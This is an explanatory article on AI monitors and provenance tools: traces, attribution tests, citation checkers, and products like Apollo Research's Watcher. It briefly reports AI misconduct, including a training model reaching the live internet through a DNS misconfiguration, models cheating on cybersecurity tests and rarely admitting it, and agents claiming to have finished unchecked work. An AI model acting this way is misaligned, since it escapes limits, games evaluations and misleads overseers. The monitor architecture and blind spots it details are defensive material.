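# Using one AI model to trace another's sources and report how it combined them

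## What does a tool that monitors another AI system do?

An AI monitor is software that examines the work of another AI system, the *monitored model*, and reports what it finds. Like the monitored model, the monitor is usually built on a language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A person reads the monitor's report and decides what to do. That person may be a security engineer on call, a researcher reviewing last week's experiments, or someone who wants to know whether to believe an answer.

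Some people use these tools to check a model's conduct, such as whether it broke a rule, cheated on a test or accessed a system without permission. Others use them to trace a statement's provenance, meaning where it came from and how the model put it together. Both tasks involve reconstructing what the model did from the evidence it left.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case of the first sort from September 2026. A model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

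### What there is to read

A language model can draw on two stores of information when it answers. The *context window* is the text it can take in at one time, which consists of its instructions, the user's question, any documents, and its own words so far. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state without a document. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many products add *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web and places what it finds in the context window. The answer doesn't reliably show which store a given statement came from.

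An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Each request to a tool is a *tool call*, and the result goes back into the context window for the next step. The *transcript* records the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and messages of one run in order. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and the transcript includes it when it is available. The transcript does not include the *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text.

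### Why people hand the reading to another model

The main reason to use an AI monitor is the volume of material. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Routine work also produces a lot of material. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a frontier reasoning model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week. At both companies, the monitor's verdict could come after the session had ended, and sometimes after a colleague had merged the code.

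By November 2026, AI monitors were the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is common to use a language model as the monitor, alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring.

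A monitor is useful partly because a model may not admit what it did when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. When AISI asked them about it, they identified their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI relied on manual review and a monitor built on a language model.

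Automated reading also requires storage and computing. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, consider a bank whose agents take on new clients. If the bank logs every reasoning step and tool call, storage and processing become impractical, and other companies hold much of the data. Running a second model over the log adds computing cost. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations, at one point added 23% to the cost of running the model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share it flags.

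A person still has to review the monitor's alerts, and its error rates affect how many of those alerts are false. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and does something it should not in 20 of them. The monitor flags 16 of those 20, so its *recall*, the share of real cases that it flags, is 80%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless runs, a *false positive rate* of 5%. The person who reviews the resulting 65 alerts finds a real problem in 16 of them, or about one in four. That share is the monitor's *precision*. Most of the alerts are false, even with a 5% false positive rate, because harmless runs far outnumber the others. Developers can make a monitor more sensitive, but in tests on transcripts that people had already labelled, Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they got.

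### What the monitor has access to

A monitor with **outputs only** has the finished answer but no information about how the model arrived at it. It can fact-check the answer by looking for documents that confirm or contradict it. It cannot establish where the model got the answer, since two models can write the same sentence for different reasons.

A monitor with the transcript can establish which searches the agent ran, which documents they returned, and whether the agent opened a page before citing it. If a document never entered the context window, the agent did not read it during the run, although it may have seen the same text in training. A document that did enter the context window may still have had no effect on the answer. A monitor that can also rerun the model can test for an effect by removing the document, repeating the run and comparing the answers, a procedure called *ablation*.

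*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that in practical settings, monitors that can read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring the chain of thought to spot an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this will miss some misbehaviour.

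Giving a monitor more to read can also make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security exercise in which AISI set one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to monitor another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not state how many transcripts were compared or why the monitor got worse, so the 51% figure does not establish a general rate.

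Access to **the model's internals** means being able to read its activations, which in practice only whoever runs the model can do. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that scores activations for some kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal system. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further stage of automated investigation and finally human responders. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, to check what they miss. The reviewer works from recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, while the investigative agent can search all the available transcripts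 and write code to examine the evidence. Some traffic, including frontier training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

Finally, a monitor might have **the training data**, which it needs to identify the texts that gave a model the knowledge stored in its parameters. Few outsiders have this access, and even developers find the tracing hard, because the direct test would be to retrain the model without the text in question.

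How well a monitor works depends on both its access and how much of the monitored model's behaviour shows up in the evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as how far people can work out, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have, what the system is doing and whether it is working as they intended. A companion post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines it more briefly as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether the model will cause harm. Under any of these definitions, a very capable monitor can fail because the system it watches leaves too little evidence.

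Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report drawing on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of current oversight to erode unless developers intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found in tests that many of the relevant properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Three questions about one sentence

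All of this applies to provenance as much as to misconduct, but provenance has an extra difficulty. "Where did this come from?" sounds like one question, and it is at least three. An invented example helps to pull them apart. A user asks a model how a firm's revenue developed in 2025, and retrieval places four documents in the context window:

- Document A says that the firm's 2024 revenue was $40 million.
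- Document B says that its 2025 revenue was $48 million.
- Document C, a press release, says that revenue grew 25% in 2025.
- Document D is irrelevant.

The model answers: "Revenue grew 20% in 2025, to $48 million."

The $48 million is easy to trace because document B states it. The 20% appears in none of the four documents, but it is correct if A and B are, since (48 − 40) / 40 = 0.20. A tool's claim to give "the source" of the 20% could mean any of the following.

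**Does a source support the claim?** A source supports a claim if someone who read the source would agree that the claim follows from it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the search for such sources *corroborative attribution*. Its formal test takes one piece of the answer and one source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the piece and 0 otherwise. The standard can be strict or loose. Exact match requires the same words in the source, valid paraphrase requires a rewording that keeps the meaning, and textual entailment requires that the piece follow logically from the source.

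Document B passes even the strictest standard for "$48 million". For "20%", every document scores 0 by every standard, because A and B each contain half of the calculation, C gives a different figure, and D contains nothing relevant. Worledge and colleagues allow a tool to split a sentence into clauses, so that different sources can support different parts. This separates the $48 million from the 20%, but it doesn't resolve the 20%, which is a single number that rests on two documents. The figure follows only if the tool treats A and B together as one source. So A and B support the 20% only jointly, and C contradicts it. The verdict would be the same if a different model, or a person, had written the sentence.

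**Did a source cause the claim?** *Contributive attribution* looks for the sources that led a particular model to its output. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparison with a model that never trained on the source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, and developers remove one document from the training data and train again. If the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", the model no longer gives the exact figure, so the document contributed. If the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same in different units, so the document did not contribute in this sense. Existing methods mostly estimate the change in the model's *loss* instead (roughly, how improbable the original answer is under the model), and they can pick out training documents unrelated to the subject.

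The formal definition covers only training data. Later researchers, including Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) in *GenerationPrograms*, applied the idea to documents in the context window. The comparison takes far less compute there, because a tool can delete a document and rerun the model without retraining it. Here, *causal attribution* means finding the text, whether in the training data or the context window, without which the model would have answered differently.

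The four documents and the answer do not show how the model arrived at the 20%. It may have calculated the figure from A and B, in which case it should stop giving 20% when the tool deletes A, and perhaps give the 25% in C instead. Or it may have learned the figure from a news article in its training data. It could then still give 20% after the tool deletes both A and B, even though those documents support the figure. The press release, C, may also have led the model to mention a growth rate, even though it contradicts the 20%. Without C, the model might have given only the two revenue figures.

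**How did the model combine its sources?** *Integration* is how a model combines several sources, its parametric knowledge and its own inference into one output. Showing that A and B both mattered does not show what the model did with them, or with C. The model may have detected the conflict between the press release and the revenue figures and resolved it in favor of the figures, or it may not have used C at all. A reader deciding how far to trust the next answer would want to know which.

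Wan and colleagues have a model first write a small program of text operations and then carry it out, so that the program records which source sentences went into each sentence of the answer. Their operations are paraphrase, compression, fusion (merging several sentences into one) and extraction. None of these covers the arithmetic needed to produce the 20%. A complete account of that figure would show the model taking $40 million from A and $48 million from B and dividing the difference by the earlier figure. It would also include what the model did with the 25% in C.

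A tool that treats these questions as one can mislead people while looking thorough. Suppose it cites B for "$48 million" and C for "20%", because C is the only document about growth. Every part of the answer now has a citation, but C doesn't support "20%", so the tool scores 50% on what Worledge and colleagues call attribution precision. C might still be one of the sources that led the model to write "20%". Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs corroborating sources to show that the contract complies with local law, and contributing sources to show whether the model took its clauses from contracts written for another state.

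## How do such tools record an agent's work and turn it into a report?

To find out how a model arrived at "20%", an investigator needs a record that the software running the model made during the run. Engineers decide in advance what to keep, often with cost and privacy in mind, and a monitor can report only on what they kept.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for recording how software runs. The basic record is the *span*, which OpenTelemetry defines as a unit of work or operation. Each span has a name, start and end times, a status and an identifier. It also includes the identifier of its parent span, which links the spans of one job into a *trace*. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop.

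OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies this format to model calls, retrieval and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the creation and invocation of agents. The revenue question from the previous section might produce three spans:

```
invoke_agent     answer the revenue question
├── retrieval    returns documents A, B, C and D
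└── chat         the model reads the question and documents, and answers
```

The chat span must name the operation and the provider, as well as the requested model if the software knows it. A separate field names the model that responded. The conventions also recommend recording token counts and settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Anyone rerunning the call with a document removed will need those settings.

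Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not capture the text of instructions, messages, outputs, tool results, search queries or retrieved documents unless a developer opts in, although a provenance tool needs this text most. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that the text is often large and sensitive, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and a company may want different access rules for operational data and user data. A developer who opts in can write the text onto the spans, which suits manageable volumes, for example before a product goes live. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span.

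Opting in doesn't guarantee a usable record. The entry for a retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the document's text is optional. A trace could therefore show that retrieval returned document B with a score of 0.87 without including the $48 million. If someone edited B the next day, a monitor that looked it up would check the answer against different text.

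The format is also unfinished. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Srikumar and Nguyen want the whole industry to share a format that records which model ran, which tools it called and what data it accessed. They would build in privacy rules from the start, covering who can read the logs and how long companies keep them.

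Before agents were in wide use, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that governing them requires *visibility*, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom they are used. They assessed three ways to get it: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They pointed out that monitoring doesn't require logs. A messaging service can delete a harmful message as it arrives without keeping the conversation, and some cloud providers already offered business customers a similar arrangement for language models. This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves investigators without a record if a problem is discovered later.

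Chan and colleagues also noted that the company running an agent can see how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the company providing the tool can see more of what happened to the tool. An investigator may need both companies' logs, and may need them long after the agent has stopped running.

### A graph of what came from what

A trace shows which larger operation each operation was part of. Provenance also requires knowing which data each piece of data came from. An older standard, *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, covers this. It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

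An *entity* in this model is a piece of data, such as a document or an answer. An *activity* is a process, such as a model call. PROV also has a class called "agent", which covers any person or software responsible for an activity, so it is broader than the sense of "agent" used here. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can *derive* from another. The revenue example looks like this:

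```
What the log records

  question ──┐
  A ─────────┤
  B ─────────┼──> model call ──> "Revenue grew 20% in 2025, to $48 million."
  C ─────────┤
  D ─────────┘

One possible account of the derivation

  B ───────────────────────────> "$48 million"
  A and B ──> (48 − 40) / 40 ──> "20%"
```

Software can draw the upper graph from the trace without any judgement, as long as the trace includes the retrieved documents. The lower graph is a hypothesis about what the model did.

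*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agents, examines how well PROV can describe a run. PROV's relations for use, generation and derivation apply unchanged. Others, such as one step triggering another or new information invalidating old, exist in PROV only in a weaker form than agents require. "Support" and "contradict" have no direct equivalent, because establishing them means comparing the content of a claim with the content of the evidence. So neither graph would show that document C contradicts the 20%, however carefully the software kept its records. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard for workflows that agents steer, on the grounds that earlier PROV extensions for agents predate such workflows and lack their core concepts.

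Derivation has a difficulty of its own. The log shows that all four documents were in the context window when the model wrote its answer, including D, which has nothing to do with revenue. In an ordinary program, an engineer could read the code and see which inputs each output depends on. A language model takes in the whole context window, and no line of code ties the 20% to two documents out of four. **A log shows what the model could have used, and a tool that works from the log alone has to treat everything written after a document was read as possibly derived from it.**

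This quickly stops being informative in a long run. If an agent takes 50 steps and every step's output stays in the context window, step 2 may derive from step 1, step 3 from steps 1 and 2, and so on, which makes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible links. The agent may have relied on only a few dozen of them. Agent software may also shorten a long context by replacing old steps with a summary, so a document can leave the window while its content remains in the summary. To trace that content, a tool needs the exact messages that went into each model call.

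The broad reading is useful to a company that fears a leak, which may want to treat everything an agent wrote after opening a confidential file as contaminated, even if most of it is harmless. A complete log can also rule out copying from pages that never entered the context window. But a log doesn't record what the model learned in training, so if the 20% came from there, the graph omits its real source and A and B appear to be the sources.

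### From transcripts to findings

Several tools analyse these transcripts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Docent, which the research lab Transluce released in 2025, is for people who study agents. So is Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that works with AISI's testing framework, Inspect. *Watcher*, by Apollo Research, documents a commercial product for companies whose programmers use coding agents. Apollo studies and monitors misbehaviour in AI systems. These tools differ in purpose but go through similar steps.

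**Selecting.** The user first chooses which transcripts to examine, such as every failed run of one model. In Analyzer, Watcher's review tool, a security team can filter sessions by severity, status, date or type of failure, and search by code repository. The findings apply only to the chosen transcripts. If 30% of the failed runs contain an invented figure, the share among successful runs is still unknown.

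**Classifying.** The tool then answers the same question about each transcript. Scout can do this with a text pattern or a language model. A pattern search for "20%" would correctly find no match in the four revenue documents. A language model could also detect that the figure follows from A and B, but it might make a mistake. With Docent, the user describes a behaviour in ordinary language and a model searches for it.

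Watcher uses a *rubric*, a written scale with criteria. Its default security monitor for whole sessions uses a 1-to-10 scale to score nine kinds of problem, including exposed passwords, insecure code and *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in outside material change what an agent does. Apollo Research bases the score on harm to the organisation, so the same action can score lower in a temporary test environment with fake data than on a live system with real credentials.

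**Clustering.** Unlike a rubric, which finds only the problems its writer thought of, Clio groups conversations without a list of expected topics. A model first writes short descriptions of each conversation's attributes, such as its subject or task. The system converts these descriptions into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and groups those that are near each other. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it recovered the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test shows that the grouping works when conversations have clear topics. Rare errors in an agent's reasoning are harder to find, because the model that writes the first description may leave them out.

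**Summarising.** A model writes a title and description for each cluster from the short descriptions, not the full conversations. A mistake in the first step can therefore reach the final report without anyone seeing the text that would expose it. At this stage, Watcher's Analyzer reports the number of sessions and blocked actions, failures by category, and the trend over time.

Docent and Scout link each finding to the messages that support it. In Analyzer, clicking a session opens the full transcript, with grades and explanations beside each message, and Slack alerts link to the session. To protect users, Clio shows analysts summaries instead of conversations and drops clusters that represent too few people. This suits a study of a million users, but a reader couldn't use it to check one disputed claim.

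Software can easily check that a quotation occurs in the transcript, but checking that the quotation proves the finding is much harder. For example, a monitor might report that the model calculated the 20% from A and B, and quote both documents accurately. The quotations would show that the model had access to the figures, but the calculation would still be the monitor's guess.

Human reviewers can also rely too heavily on an agent's own account of its work. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI developers oversee their coding agents. When an agent hands over its code, it attaches an explanation of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to go along with it. The researchers also found that when a developer switches to a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with what was normal for the old one until someone updates the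 rules.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A reader who finds a bad result often wants to know where the error began. Suppose one agent looks up the revenue figures, a second does the arithmetic, and a third writes in the summary that revenue grew 25%. If the first agent passed on only the press release, the error began with that agent, even though the third wrote the number.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can locate that point. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then had models read the logs in three ways:

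- all at once, with the whole log in the context window
- step by step, with the model deciding after each step whether the decisive error had occurred
- by binary search, with the model repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the error

The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than chance. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. The low score for steps is understandable, because the definition depends on whether a different action would have saved the task, and the models had only the log of the failed run.

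*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Patronus AI, set a broader task. People marked 841 errors in 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. The traces use a format based on OpenTelemetry's. A model had to list the errors in each trace, giving the category of each error and the span where it occurred. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on category and location combined. Some traces were too long for a model's context window.

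Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better. At the published rates, though, the step a monitor flags as the point where a run went wrong is a place for the investigator to start reading, but not enough on its own to justify disciplining a supplier or retraining an agent.

### Checking actions before they run

Reviewing a transcript afterwards can't stop an agent from deleting a database, so Apollo Research's Watcher uses two kinds of live monitor. *Blocking monitors* intercept single actions that could do irreversible harm. *Trailing monitors* periodically scan a stretch of the session in the background for patterns that no single action would reveal, such as an agent claiming to have finished without checking its work.

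Each blocked call makes a programmer wait, and a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a session, so the blocking monitor works in layers. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives figures for each layer, mostly from the company's own traffic. For every 10,000 actions, they work out roughly as follows:

| Layer | How it decides | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed text patterns approve or deny the action | settles about 5,500 |
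| Triage | A small, fast model scores the rest and passes on anything doubtful | passes on about 600 |
| Gateway | A larger model makes the final decision | total blocked: fewer than 10 |

If the final score is high enough, Watcher can refuse the action and send its reasoning back to the coding agent, which can try something else. If the score falls in a middle range, Watcher asks the engineer to approve, deny or revise the action. Companies can set both thresholds.

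The score runs from 1 to 10 and measures what Apollo Research calls loss of control. An action can score high because it does damage or because it shows that the agent is no longer following the user's intent. Reading a file of passwords for no good reason is a 5, overwriting the history of a code branch that colleagues are using is a 7, and exposing the passwords is a 9. The score also depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Apollo has the monitor use judgement instead of fixed rules because the same command can be routine or dangerous. Installing a package, for example, may be necessary for the task, or it may download malicious code.

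The rules layer limits when the system applies that judgement. By default, Watcher approves read-only tools without grading them, so an agent that opens the password file with such a tool would not receive the 5 unless another rule catches it. This default saves a lot of time because agents read constantly, but a company with sensitive files can change it.

Apollo Research reports that the default version caught 92.9% of high-severity failures (scores of 8 to 10), including all of the 9s and 10s, and blocked none of the harmless calls (scores of 1 to 3). The test set had 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. Apollo made it by inserting failures of a chosen severity into recordings of real coding work. To check the labels, a researcher scored more than 100 steps by hand, and the company developed an automated labelling process and compared its results with those scores.

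These are good results, but they come from Apollo, which sells the monitor, and there are reasons to expect weaker results in practice. Apollo adjusted the prompts, models and thresholds to do well on its own evaluations, which tends to inflate the final scores. The labelling relied on frontier models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitor uses other models from the same two companies, so a blind spot they share would not show up as an error. The headline figures also exclude scores of 4 to 7, where a programmer and a security team are most likely to disagree.

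Apollo also tested how much of the transcript to give the monitor. More context almost always helped, unlike in the AISI exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, where the monitor missed more violations once it had the chain of thought. But full transcripts were slow and expensive to process, so Apollo removes only the tool outputs, which make up most of the tokens. This reduced accuracy only slightly, and it is sensible for a monitor that looks for dangerous commands. It would not work for tracing sources, because the tool outputs contain the retrieved documents. The monitor could see that the agent searched for revenue figures and answered "20%", but not what the search returned.

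Trailing monitors can also change the run they watch. When a score passes a threshold, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's context, and Apollo Research finds that agents generally follow these suggestions. Anyone who later traces the agent's work has to count the suggestion as a possible source.

Watcher has many competitors. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen products for monitoring AI systems or the computers they run on, including Langfuse, Arize, Datadog and services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Several of these companies already sold monitoring for ordinary software.

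### What logging and checking cost

Apollo used 7,500 tool calls from its own coding sessions to measure how much Watcher adds to an agent's cost and running time. The default version added an estimated 3–5% to the cost and 6–8% to the time. A "Lite" version, which sends fewer actions to a cheaper final model, added 1–3% to the cost and 8–12% to the time. It caught 88.4% of the high-severity failures.

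The percentages are low because the larger model processes only a small share of the traffic, which is also how Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers to about 1%. This makes the triage layer critical, since the larger model never checks an action that triage has approved. Apollo therefore picked a triage model that tends to send too many actions to the larger model.

Storage is harder to reduce in this way, because nobody knows in advance which runs someone will want to trace. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to log in more detail where the stakes are higher, so that an agent checking loan applications leaves a fuller record than one summarising meeting notes. They point to network security, where operators coped with the volume by sampling, for example logging one packet of data in every 1,000. Sampling works well for estimating how often something happens but badly for tracing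 a single answer. If the record of retrieving document A is missing, the log no longer shows where the 20% came from.

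## How can a tool check that a source supports what a model says?

A log can show that documents A and B were in the context window when the model wrote "20%", but not whether they support the figure. Automatic checkers compare the claim with the documents, mostly in four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "Revenue grew 20% in 2025, to $48 million" contains a growth rate and a revenue figure.
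2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by adding the firm's name and the two years that the growth rate compares.
3. Collect passages that might support the claim. These can be the passages the model cited, or the results of a search through everything it retrieved.
4. Give the claim and the passages to a second model, which judges whether the passages support the claim.

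A mistake in an early step can make the verdict wrong. If the search in step 3 ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, it will probably put the press release, C, at the top for the growth rate, because "revenue grew 25% in 2025" is almost the same sentence as the claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this kind of search in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They note that it can't tell support from contradiction, so they have the judging model check each passage it finds.

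### The "according to" test

Step 4 needs a precise test of support. Many researchers use Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

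The test applies only to a statement that a reader can interpret without the surrounding text, as long as they know when someone made it. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because it leaves out when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. A page that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, even if the page doesn't include the number 25.

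AIS therefore allows inference, including arithmetic, so "According to A and B, the firm's revenue grew 20% in 2025" is a fair statement. "According to C, the firm's revenue grew 25% in 2025" is also fair, because AIS does not assess whether the source is right. A model that repeated the press release and cited it would pass.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned this test into two automatic scores in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, as part of a benchmark called ALCE. The scores use a natural language inference model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another.

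*Citation recall* scores each sentence. A sentence gets 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it. Otherwise it gets 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences. (This is a different quantity from a monitor's recall.)

*Citation precision* is the average score of an answer's citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

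The revenue answer is a single sentence, so its scores depend only on which documents the model cites:

| Documents cited | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2/2 = 100% |
| B | 0 | 0/1 = 0% |
| B and C | 0 | 0/2 = 0% |
| A, B and D | 1 | 2/3 = 67% |

With A and B cited, neither supports the sentence alone, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so both count. In the last row, D adds no support, so removing it changes nothing and it scores 0. These scores assume that the judge does the subtraction and division. If it doesn't, both scores in the first row drop to 0, and a correctly cited answer looks invented.

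The result for B and C depends heavily on the definition. The same citations scored 50% on Worledge and colleagues' measure, which can treat the two clauses separately, but ALCE gives them 0 because the sentence as a whole lacks support.

### Sentences that need no citation

Some sentences in an answer don't come from the retrieved documents at all, and a low citation score for them means little. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, had people sort the sentences in 1,200 answers from four models by what each sentence rests on:

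| What the sentence rests on | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | a fact stated in one of the passages | 87.0% |
| Earlier sentences in the answer | a calculation from figures already given | 9.3% |
| The model's own knowledge | the formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass | 3.1% |
| The user's question | an opening sentence that repeats the question | 0.6% |

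The annotators rated citations from 1 to 5, but only for sentences based on retrieved text. They could see every retrieved passage, including those the model hadn't cited, and could lower a citation's rating if a more credible passage was available. A science-fiction script might support a statement about inertia, but a physics textbook would be a better source. ALCE's scores don't account for uncited passages, so an answer that cites passages A and B gets full marks even if it doesn't mention that passage C contradicts them.

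Xu and colleagues also built an automatic version on GPT-4o. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.731 for single sentences and 0.668 for whole answers, where 1 would be perfect. ALCE's recall score, with its original judge, reached 0.409 and 0.223. The comparison favours CiteEval somewhat, because the human raters followed CiteEval's own guidelines. Some of the gain probably also comes from the stronger model, since another recall score that ran on GPT-4o reached 0.607 and 0.526.

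This sorting can leave calculations unchecked. Suppose the model had written, "Revenue was $40 million in 2024 and $48 million in 2025. It therefore grew 20%." CiteEval exempts the second sentence from citation scoring because it is derived from the first, and would do so even if the calculation were wrong, so someone has to check the arithmetic separately.

The categories also don't show where the model got a fact. An annotator will put a sentence under retrieved text if a retrieved passage contains the fact, even if the model learned it in training.

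### Tracing the words a reader selects

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin et al., 2025) lets a reader who doubts only the 20% highlight it and look up its support, instead of reading every source for the whole answer. A model first rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone statement, so "20%" might become "The firm's revenue grew 20% from 2024 to 2025". The model is then prompted to return the exact source passages that support the statement. Software checks that these passages occur in the source, allowing for small differences in wording, and repeats the prompt up to five times if they don't. If the passages still don't match, the reader gets the answer's original citations or, if there are none, the full documents. For the 20%, a good result would be the sentence with $40 million in A and the sentence with $48 million in B.

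For summaries of several documents, the method cut the text a reader had to check from an average of 1,682 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". For long answers to questions, it cut the text from 4,637 words to 38.

But the short passages often left out something the reader needed. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the passages fully supported the statement 39.0% of the time for summaries and 59.5% for answers, compared with about 91% for the full documents. The passages often omitted the general subject. In one case, the method found the passages about several "issues" raised at a hearing but not the text showing that the hearing concerned the Supreme Court. The sample had only 20 examples for each condition, and a model chose the highlights by splitting answers into facts, so real readers might highlight different text.

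The researchers also tried matching the selection to the source by comparing activations instead of prompting a model. This did much worse, with automatic support scores of 13% and 18%, compared with 50% and 65% for prompting.

### How accurate the checkers are

Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. An ideal checker would score 100% in both columns:

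| Checker | Supported claims it accepts | Unsupported claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

GPT-4o caught nearly all the unsupported claims but rejected more than half of the supported ones. The small AttrScore model accepted more of the supported claims but missed more of the unsupported ones. Three of the checkers, including these two, give a graded score instead of a yes or no, and those scores separated supported claims from unsupported ones about equally well. So the checkers differ mainly in how much evidence they require before they accept a claim.

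That difference can change a study's main result. When Goo and colleagues ran all five checkers on the same set of AI-written research answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the strict checkers rejected good citations. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. On a scale where 1 means two checkers flagged the same citations, pairs of checkers scored between 0.27 and 0.30. A citation error rate measured with one of these tools is hard to interpret unless the study names the checker and shows how its judgments compare with human labels.

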